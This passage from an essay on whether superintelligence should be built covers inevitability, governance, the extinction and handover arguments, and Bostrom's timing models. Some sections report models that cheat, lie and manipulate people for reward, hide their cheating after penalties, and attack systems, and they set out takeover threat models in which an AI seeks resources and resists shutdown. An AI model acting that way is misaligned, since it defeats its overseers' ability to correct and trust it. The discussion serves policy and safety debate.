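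Bostrom proposed a related idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is plausible, but it contains no date. Suppose that somebody has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence in any given year, and that strict rules would cut this to 2 per cent (both numbers are invented). If h is the yearly chance, the chance that somebody has built it within n years is

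1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The chance that superintelligence has been built approaches 1 over time with or without the rules, so it is inevitable either way. But after ten years the chance is 89 per cent without the rules and 18 per cent with them. It passes one half after about three years without them and about 34 years with them. People who care about what happens in their own lifetimes, or who want time for safety research, have good reason to care whether the rules are in place.

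The conjecture also leaves open who will build superintelligence. "Someone will eventually build it" supports "we must build it now" only if we also assume that the result will be better if we are first. That assumption is the argument about rivals, and it needs its own evidence. Bostrom took the conjecture as a reason to influence the order in which technologies arrive, not as a reason for everyone to hurry.

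Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help make it so. If legislators are sure that restrictions will fail, they won't pass any, and the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given year stays high.

### No institution has the task of deciding

In October 1949, weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer whether the country should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee advised against it, and most of the members present wrote that nobody should ever produce such a weapon. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to continue. An official body had still considered whether to build the weapon, because a federal agency was responsible for the programme.

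No agency is responsible for superintelligence, and governments have been choosing not to create such an agency. In September 2026 all the members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American framework that encourages them to avoid setting up new AI regulators. The White House's proposed National Policy Framework (2026) wouldn't create any new regulatory bodies either. At the Delhi summit the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). People can discuss whether to build superintelligence at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July, but the dialogue can't stop a company from trying. At the dialogue, the Secretary-General called for a global system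 of governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

In May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new AI models because they could find security flaws with extraordinary speed, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The executive order that followed in June made the arrangement voluntary. In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump to complain that the review process was confidential and to ask the administration to publish its framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Even a compulsory, public review would begin after a company had trained the model.

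Local officials have more power over data centres than federal officials have over the models trained in them. A county can refuse permission for a data centre because it would be noisy or use too much water, but no office asks what the company intends to train there. Congress could decide at any time whether superintelligence should be built, but nothing obliges it to, and a bill can die in committee without any member having to vote on it.

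### The interests of those who write the agenda

The companies that signed the Accord have a great deal of money at stake. On the day they signed, news was circulating of Anthropic's prospectus for a public share sale. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect much more capable products, and an agreement that raised the possibility of not building them would have cost the signatories much of their value.

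The agreement they signed required very little of them. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. PYMNTS reports that it carries no penalties and lets companies keep their audit results private. Basu sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Technology executives had brought up the speed of development before the meeting, but none of the commitments that webindia123 reports concerns speed.

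Governments have interests too. Basu writes that Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in Dublin von der Leyen announced plans for seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe's wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. The guests at the meeting reflected these interests. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, joined the discussion of competitiveness, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined the discussion of social effects. Hinton warned the leaders that AI could destroy the world. But Costa had given them an agenda about how to compete and how to regulate, and by Martin's account Hinton himself argued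 for global regulation rather than a refusal to build.

Money doesn't explain everything, however. Fiji, the Gambia and Rwanda endorsed the Delhi declaration though they have no frontier companies to protect. Poorer countries have a different reason to pass over the question. They fear being left out, and the declaration gives a lot of space to affordable access. Some people in the industry have also spoken up despite their financial interest. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The companies' interests probably explain why the Accord is so weak, but they don't explain as well why 87 countries agreed on a text about AI that doesn't mention risk.

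### Whether there is a single decision to take

Some people leave out the question of whether to build superintelligence because they think it is badly posed. They think nobody will ever face that choice, because AI develops gradually, through the work of many people. The best-known version of this argument is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

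"AI as Normal Technology" separates AI methods from the products built on them, and those products from their adoption by firms, hospitals and courts. Each stage takes time. Factories had electric motors for decades before electricity made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. If AI spreads in this way, its effects will depend on thousands of decisions by managers, regulators and workers. Asking whether to build superintelligence would then be a bit like asking in 1890 whether to have electricity. No one was in a position to answer that, and the useful questions were how to wire buildings safely and who should own the power stations.

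Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may outperform people at many tasks without gaining control over anything, since control depends on what people allow it to do. They think policies designed to stop superintelligence could do harm. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging. The Carnegie Endowment published a related warning in 2023 under the title "How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray".

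AI has progressed very fast since then, and in November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated this view in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They accept that AI is transformative, that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly, and that it might automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect the pace of change to depend mainly on people and organisations. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they regard as the most neglected defence.

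Definitions of superintelligence differ, so developers might build it without general agreement that they had done so. The same system can be superintelligent under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and fall short of OpenAI's definition.

But a gradual process can still have stopping points. A human embryo develops continuously, and people do not agree on when it becomes a person. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock nevertheless recommended that researchers should not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The committee chose a day close to a visible change in the embryo, which gave the limit a rationale, and a limit counted in days is easy for laboratories to apply. AI has comparable points, such as when a board approves the money for a training run, a research director lets a system choose and run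 its own experiments without approval, or a utility gives AI agents control of part of the electricity grid. In each case particular people act on a particular day and could refuse to do so.

Dividing a decision into small steps can also hide its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company reaches superintelligence in 50 steps, and that each step carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if the earlier ones caused none. A committee that reviewed the steps separately might find each one reasonable and approve them all, but the chance of catastrophe over the whole series is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Somebody has to consider the series as a whole, which amounts to asking whether to build superintelligence.

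Narayanan and his colleagues could answer that these stopping points are much harder to apply than the 14-day rule for embryo research. Tests of AI systems are imprecise, and any fixed limit on the size of a training run becomes outdated as methods improve. Even the 14-day rule came under pressure once scientists learned to keep embryos alive for longer, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research stopped treating all longer experiments as forbidden.

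If each generation of AI builds the next one faster, the last few steps may take weeks, and the last practical chance to stop would come while the systems still looked manageable. If change is gradual, with organisations absorbing AI as slowly as factories absorbed electricity, there will be many chances to stop and more evidence at each. The gradual view is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single decision about whether to build superintelligence, but it still leaves many smaller decisions, most of which companies currently make by themselves.

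### Signs of change in autumn 2026

Several people who had treated superintelligence as settled became less sure of it in the autumn of 2026. The most surprising was Wang, whom Meta had put in charge of its new Superintelligence Labs division in 2025. In a November post, he asked his industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence was inevitable. An executive who believes that superintelligence will arrive regardless can defend building it by claiming to do it more carefully than others. Without that belief, the executive has to explain why it should exist.

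Wang's position doesn't go that far, and, as Fithian noted, the post did not commit Meta to slowing down. Meta also trails OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a general slowdown would probably hurt it less than them. The post is good evidence that doubt has become respectable among executives, but weak evidence about what Meta will train next year.

Altman and Brockman moved in a similar direction on 30 November, when they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit makes sense only if people can choose how far to go, which is hard to reconcile with the "unstoppable" changes Altman described in 2021.

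Outside the companies, Sanders and Casar put the question to Congress in September with their bill, and by mid-October a campaign called Team Human was calling for an international agreement to slow AI down, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report. European governments have done less. After the Dublin meeting, Dan said their problem was how to regulate for safety without delaying an economic competition that is likely to be intense. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to InfoCom, and von der Leyen has promised them an ambitious proposal for financing Europe's technology.

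## The case against building it

If superintelligence is not inevitable, people need reasons for building it or refusing to. Its opponents make three main arguments, each with its own premises. Some expect a superintelligence to escape control and kill everyone. Others think that even a system that worked as intended would leave people without a real say in how they live. Still others favor waiting because a society can reverse that decision later, while the decision to build may be permanent.

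### The extinction argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their argument has three steps.

1. Developers can't reliably give an AI system the aims they want. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had many children, and their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.
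2. Most aims conflict with human survival. Bostrom had already argued that a machine with almost any goal gains from acquiring resources and staying switched on. People use the same resources, and might switch the system off or build a rival, so removing them would serve its aims, even if it had nothing like hatred.
3. A superintelligence would win the conflict. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will win.

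Everyone dies only if all three steps are right. Suppose a reader gives each step a 70 per cent chance of being right, provided the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are right is then 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. This reader should reject the certainty of the book's title but would still have a strong reason not to build superintelligence. At 20 per cent for each step, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent, and the decision depends much more on the benefits.

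*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) compares this view with two others. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world agree that superintelligence would win any conflict, but they think its owners could control it. People who expect AI mainly to replace human labour doubt it will give anyone such overwhelming power. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, campaigns for a ban, but the comparison is still a fair guide to where people disagree.

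### Whether developers can choose an AI's aims

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can improve their safeguards gradually, along with their models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that this view has become common because companies have released many versions of their models and experimented on all of them, so researchers have been able to fail and try again. Yudkowsky fears there won't be enough time to keep doing this. He and Soares also argue in their book that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and that nobody could try again after a failure with the first system strong enough to do it.

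The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to much stronger ones. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, gave worrying evidence in a series of lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches the models to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, though the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control.

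Leike could fairly reply that developers know about these failures only because they test their models so often. But if a penalty teaches a model to hide its cheating, developers will learn less from the next round of tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the AI safety community has mostly treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

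Another objection, made in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, is that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes sense only if AI systems will have real intentions, which would require some kind of awakening. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question about words. They seem to be right, because their argument requires only that a system keep choosing actions that lead to a certain result. Stockfish does this and beats every human player, whether or not it is conscious.

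### Whether a superintelligence would kill people, and whether it would win

Christiano is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity would die out, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after an AI takeover. His doubt about extinction hardly changes what he recommends, because he would still regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

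Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the extinction argument and seeing how much more plausible it becomes. AI could help to design a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or prevent mass starvation. These are real benefits, but people would get them from systems that do what people ask, and the first step of the extinction argument is that a superintelligence would not. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to keep the benefits, and would use narrow AI systems to speed up medical research.

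The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea that a superintelligence would win a conflict with people. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, a prominent blogger, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will surpass people. That is enough for his argument about intelligence, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, because even a brilliant system would have to test a new weapon before relying on it.

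The limit on experiments would be less important in conflicts over computers and public opinion. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems might have, along with drones, robots and new weapons. Stuart Russell raises a more general worry in *What If We Succeed?* that people have power over the world because of their intelligence, so they would need a way to keep power over systems that had more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that control also depends on what people allow a system to do.

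Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts that some powerful systems may be misaligned but thinks humanity could survive them. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he imagines a world in which a small fraction of AI systems are misaligned and the aligned majority could help people detect and contain them. His answer to the third step therefore depends on developers having mostly succeeded at the first.

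### What experts estimate

People who work on AI now often discuss the probability of catastrophe, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many of those she met in San Francisco put it at 10 per cent or more. Two earlier studies were more systematic. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated the risks for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, and Rafizadeh (2026), in the Arab News column *Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?*, reports that of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

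| Who gave the estimate | When | What would happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording |
| AI specialists in the tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
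| Hinton | Cited in November 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Hubinger | Reported in 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10 per cent |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | About 50 per cent |

These numbers describe different events, and the two group exercises took place before the very rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. The researchers' survey also shows how unreliable such estimates are. Some respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at a median of 5 per cent, while others put the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI at a median of 10 per cent. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome.

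Christiano says he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate the risk, so any number is a subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from much the same facts in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. They would be right to object if a government allowed a project at 4 per cent and stopped it at 6. But the estimates show that many well-informed people think the danger is far from negligible. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, multiplied by eight billion people, gives an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and rejecting that calculation as a guess does not show that the real danger is smaller.

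### Amodei's reply

The best reply to the extinction argument is that the risk is not fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He therefore thinks the question is how to build AI as well as whether to.

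Christiano agrees that the risk depends on what people do. His coin-flip estimate is for the fastest and easiest path, and he hopes for much better odds. But he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will.

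Amodei's reply also depends on who builds superintelligence. Suppose that careful development carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and careless development a 50 per cent chance (both numbers are invented). If there is a 90 per cent chance that the first builder is careful, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6 per cent, almost all of it from the careless case. To bring the total down to 2 per cent, the chance that the first builder is careful would have to be about 98 per cent. Amodei has two answers. Carefully built AI could help to defend against the careless kind, and Anthropic's example can push other companies to improve, for instance when job candidates choose the company because of a safety practice. He concedes that his company's influence is greater when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field.

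Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that superintelligence could not be built safely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agrees that this would be a reason to stop, but argues that the evidence already shows safe building is impossible with today's methods. Anthropic would judge for itself when to stop, though, and a share sale worth a great deal of money could influence its judgment.

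### Handover without any rebellion

According to the handover argument, people would gradually lose the power to decide anything important even if everything Amodei hopes for came true. This would happen even with aligned machines and no deaths.

In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in his own name, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, imagines one way this could happen. A company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners will have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Competition would then push other companies to do the same. At a Harvard lecture in October, Ball called this future a "silent consensus" in the AI industry, which he said people shared because they thought it inevitable rather than good. He rejects it, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean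 Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the mechanism to governments and culture. It argues that societies have served human interests fairly well because governments needed workers to tax and companies needed staff and customers. If AI does the work, that need disappears. AI companies could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would make them richer. People could still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less effect.

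Some writers support deliberately handing decisions to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and their values can improve through reflection. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She asks how anyone could determine that it was aligned, and how most people would get to consent.

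Unlike the extinction argument, the argument against handover therefore depends on the value judgment that governing ourselves is worth something even if a machine would govern better. Amodei believes this, while Bentham's Bulldog seems willing to give up much of our self-government in exchange for better decisions. No technical discovery could settle their disagreement.

### The quarrel over "handoverism"

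The Axios report about Anthropic turned this into a public quarrel in late November 2026. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes the accusation that some employees associated with Amodei think people will and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. It also reports that competitors privately worried such talk would increase political opposition to the industry, which gave them a commercial reason to object even if their objections were sincere.

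Amodei's denial, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, distinguished governing from doing tasks. Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have always promised faster and better decisions, and democracies should refuse to trade legitimacy for efficiency whether the ruler is a dictator or a machine. He considered it a separate matter, and often a good idea, to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. He would consider limits where automation went too far, including on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

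In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz found was a company slide from 2023.

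Mowshowitz thinks the plans matter more than anyone's sincerity. He wrote on 4 December that the alternatives to handover he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last. The only other plan he knows that is less "doomed" than handover is not to build superintelligent AI. Ball's company explains the instability. Even if most people wanted to keep deciding for themselves, those who delegated more to AI would outcompete them. A single government or company could prevent this by controlling all the powerful systems, but then it would rule everyone else.

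Barak offers the most concrete alternative. By Mowshowitz's account, he wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead and keep misaligned ones below the level where they could endanger the world. Barak admits the current path will not achieve this. His plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Leike also disavows the silent consensus, but Mowshowitz doesn't describe an alternative plan from him.

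*Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, helps explain what Barak's plan would leave to people. It distinguishes trusting AI systems from letting them make the big decisions. A government that relied on AI monitors would still make its own decisions, but it would already be trusting the monitors, and if they were misaligned, its decisions might have no effect. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts a limited kind of trust, in which people would rely on AI to deal with the urgent risks of powerful AI but would still make long-run choices, such as how the Earth should be governed, themselves.

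Defenders of human control can also point out that political leaders already depend on advisers who know far more than they do, and that a president doesn't lose authority by employing expert economists. But the president can replace the economists, and all of them live in the society they advise on. Nobody knows whether people could dismiss advisers who ran the power grid and outperformed every possible replacement. Ball is somewhat encouraged that, so far, AI has advanced faster than many people expected while far fewer workers than expected have lost their jobs. He admits he could be wrong if autonomous companies begin to outcompete those run by people.

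Mowshowitz has shown that the companies lack a stable plan for keeping people in charge, but this doesn't prove that none is possible. He says it would be really good if somebody found a better one.

### Which decision can people take back?

A society that decides not to build superintelligence this year can still build it next year, but if it builds a system that escapes control, it may have no later choice to make. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this kind of asymmetry in 1974, using the example of a valley that people could develop or preserve. If people may learn more later and can't undo the development, they have an extra reason to wait, even when developing now looks better on average.

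The strength of that reason depends on the risk and on how much people would learn by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future without superintelligence is worth 1, a successful superintelligence is worth 3 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that waiting reduces the value of success by 5 per cent, and that by the end of the wait researchers know for certain whether building is safe. If p is the chance that building is unsafe, building now is worth (1 − p) × 3, and waiting is worth (1 − p) × 2.85 + p × 1.

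| Chance of catastrophe | Value of building now | Value of waiting, then building only if safe | Chance of a permanent ban that would cancel the advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.85 | 2.76 | None needed, since waiting is already worse |
| 20 per cent | 2.40 | 2.48 | About 5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.50 | 1.93 | About 46 per cent |

Building now is better than never building in every row, but waiting is better still in two of them. The last column accounts for the chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent. At a 20 per cent risk, waiting is only slightly better than building now, and a one-in-twenty chance of a permanent ban is enough to cancel its advantage. At a 50 per cent risk, a temporary ban would be worthwhile even if it had a two-in-five chance of becoming permanent. If researchers learned nothing while waiting, building now would be better than waiting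 in every row. The irreversibility argument therefore still requires an estimate of the risk and a reason to expect that research will succeed.

Some bans have been easier to reverse than others. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. In February 1975 attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in 2023, and a return to nuclear power becomes much more expensive once the operators dismantle the plants and the engineers find other work.

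A ban on superintelligence might last for similar reasons, as researchers moved to other fields and the officials who enforced it gained an interest in keeping it. The strongest version of the worry is that enforcing a ban for decades would require so much surveillance that a government could use it to entrench itself. Even so, people could still repeal the ban, and they have overthrown many governments that meant to rule forever. Waiting also does harm that repeal can't undo, because some people will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and Bostrom's calculation of the best time to build starts from these deaths.

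Not every decision to build is irreversible. A company can delete a model after training if it dislikes what it finds. The choice becomes hard to undo once the system escapes, or once hospitals, banks and armies can't function without it. Christiano thinks that shutting down a system that was trying to take over would be harder than it sounds. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* otherwise looks forward to a handover, but it recommends keeping human institutions in case people need to reverse it.

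### "Never" and "not yet"

Despite their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares are not permanently opposed to superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false choice and want people to take the time to do it properly. In *Aligned to whom?*, they advise world leaders to first decide whether to rush ahead, and only then argue about what to do with a safe superintelligence, because treating it as a prize encourages countries to race for it.

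Christiano also holds "not yet". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's advice as pausing improvements to the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment are ready. Alexander favours a global pause but opposes asking companies or countries to stop alone. Mowshowitz disputes that position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the world needs better safety methods, better measurement of risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. Amodei is closer to "yes, but slowly", and considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

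Few people in this debate argue that superintelligence should never be built. Joy came close in 2000 when he proposed relinquishing dangerous technologies, and Ansari called for Congress to ban superintelligence without setting a condition for lifting the ban. The handover argument gives the best support for never building it, because proof that a superintelligence was perfectly aligned would remove the fear of extinction but would not give people back the decisions they had handed over. Mowshowitz relies on that argument but still leaves room for a better plan.

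How much the two positions differ also depends on the condition for ending the wait. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's Statement depends partly on broad scientific agreement about safety. If "broad" means most researchers in the field, they might agree within years of a breakthrough in alignment. If a minority could block agreement, the prohibition might last for generations, though signing the Statement did not mean endorsing a permanent ban.

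## The case for building it

The case for building superintelligence starts from the great deal of good it would do if it did what people asked, and from what people lose each year without it. Most people who want to wait also expect that good. In 2014, Bostrom wanted to solve the control problem first. He has since calculated how much risk people alive today should accept to have superintelligence sooner, and his answer is surprisingly large.

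### The promised benefits and the cost of delay

The largest potential benefit is medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is more cautious, forecasting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, with experiments and clinical trials limiting the pace.

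Another argument for building superintelligence is faster economic growth. Income per person doubles in about 35 years if it grows at 2 per cent a year, and in about seven if it grows at 10 per cent. Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would help humanity survive threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

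Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". By his figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved them all, a one-year delay would mean roughly as many deaths as the Second World War. The true number would be lower, because some people would die in accidents and others before a treatment reached them, but it could still be very large.

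### The surgery comparison

Opponents of fast AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. The right choice depends on how dangerous the operation is and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

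The comparison is useful because it shows that refusing also has a downside, but it doesn't fit as well on consent or on who is put at risk. A heart patient agrees to the operation and is the only one who dies if it goes wrong. A superintelligence that escaped control could also kill children with decades ahead of them and people who had opposed building it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

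The simplest calculation has the same form as the household's choice about a wealth fund, but Bostrom measures everything in years of remaining life for an average person alive today. Without superintelligence, he puts this at 40 years, since people live to about 73 and half of them are under about 30. After a successful launch, he supposes that medicine could hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. After a catastrophe they would have no years left. If x is the chance of catastrophe, building raises life expectancy when

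(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

By this calculation, building superintelligence would be well worthwhile even if the chance of an AI takeover were 50 per cent, as Christiano estimates for the fastest path.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying stays at m, the average remaining life is 1/m years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and launching immediately is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

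x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

| Remaining life after success | Quality of life after success | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97.1 per cent |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6 per cent |
| 60 years | Same as now | 33.3 per cent |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7 per cent |
| 60 years | Ten times as good | 93.3 per cent |

The 97 per cent limit depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to reverse, the limit would fall to one in three. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year assumption conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet shown that medicine can keep a person's risk of death at a 20-year-old's level for even one century.

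The highest risk worth taking also falls if people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Suppose they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate. A life with a yearly death rate m is then worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. The 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the limit drops from 97 per cent to 44. A person can therefore accept all of Bostrom's medical predictions and still refuse a 50 per cent risk.

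### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die before the launch. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how to balance the two. It leaves out the years that people live while they wait and looks only at a person's chance of being alive after a successful launch. If p is the chance of catastrophe at the time of launch, the person's chance after a wait of t years is

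e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, which shrinks by a proportion m₀ each year. The second is the chance that the launch succeeds. If safety research makes p fall at a rate k, this factor grows by a proportion k × p/(1 − p). The best moment comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

p/(1 − p) = m₀/k.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every two years, so k is about 0.35, and m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025. Then p/(1 − p) should be about 0.072 at launch, which means waiting about 3.1 years, until the risk falls to 6.7 per cent. Bostrom's full formula, which includes the years people live while they wait, gives 3.2 years and a risk of 6.5 per cent.

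The condition does not depend on the starting risk, so a project that began at 50 per cent should also launch when its risk falls to 6.7 per cent, but that would take nearly six years. Bostrom's own results for several starting risks are below.

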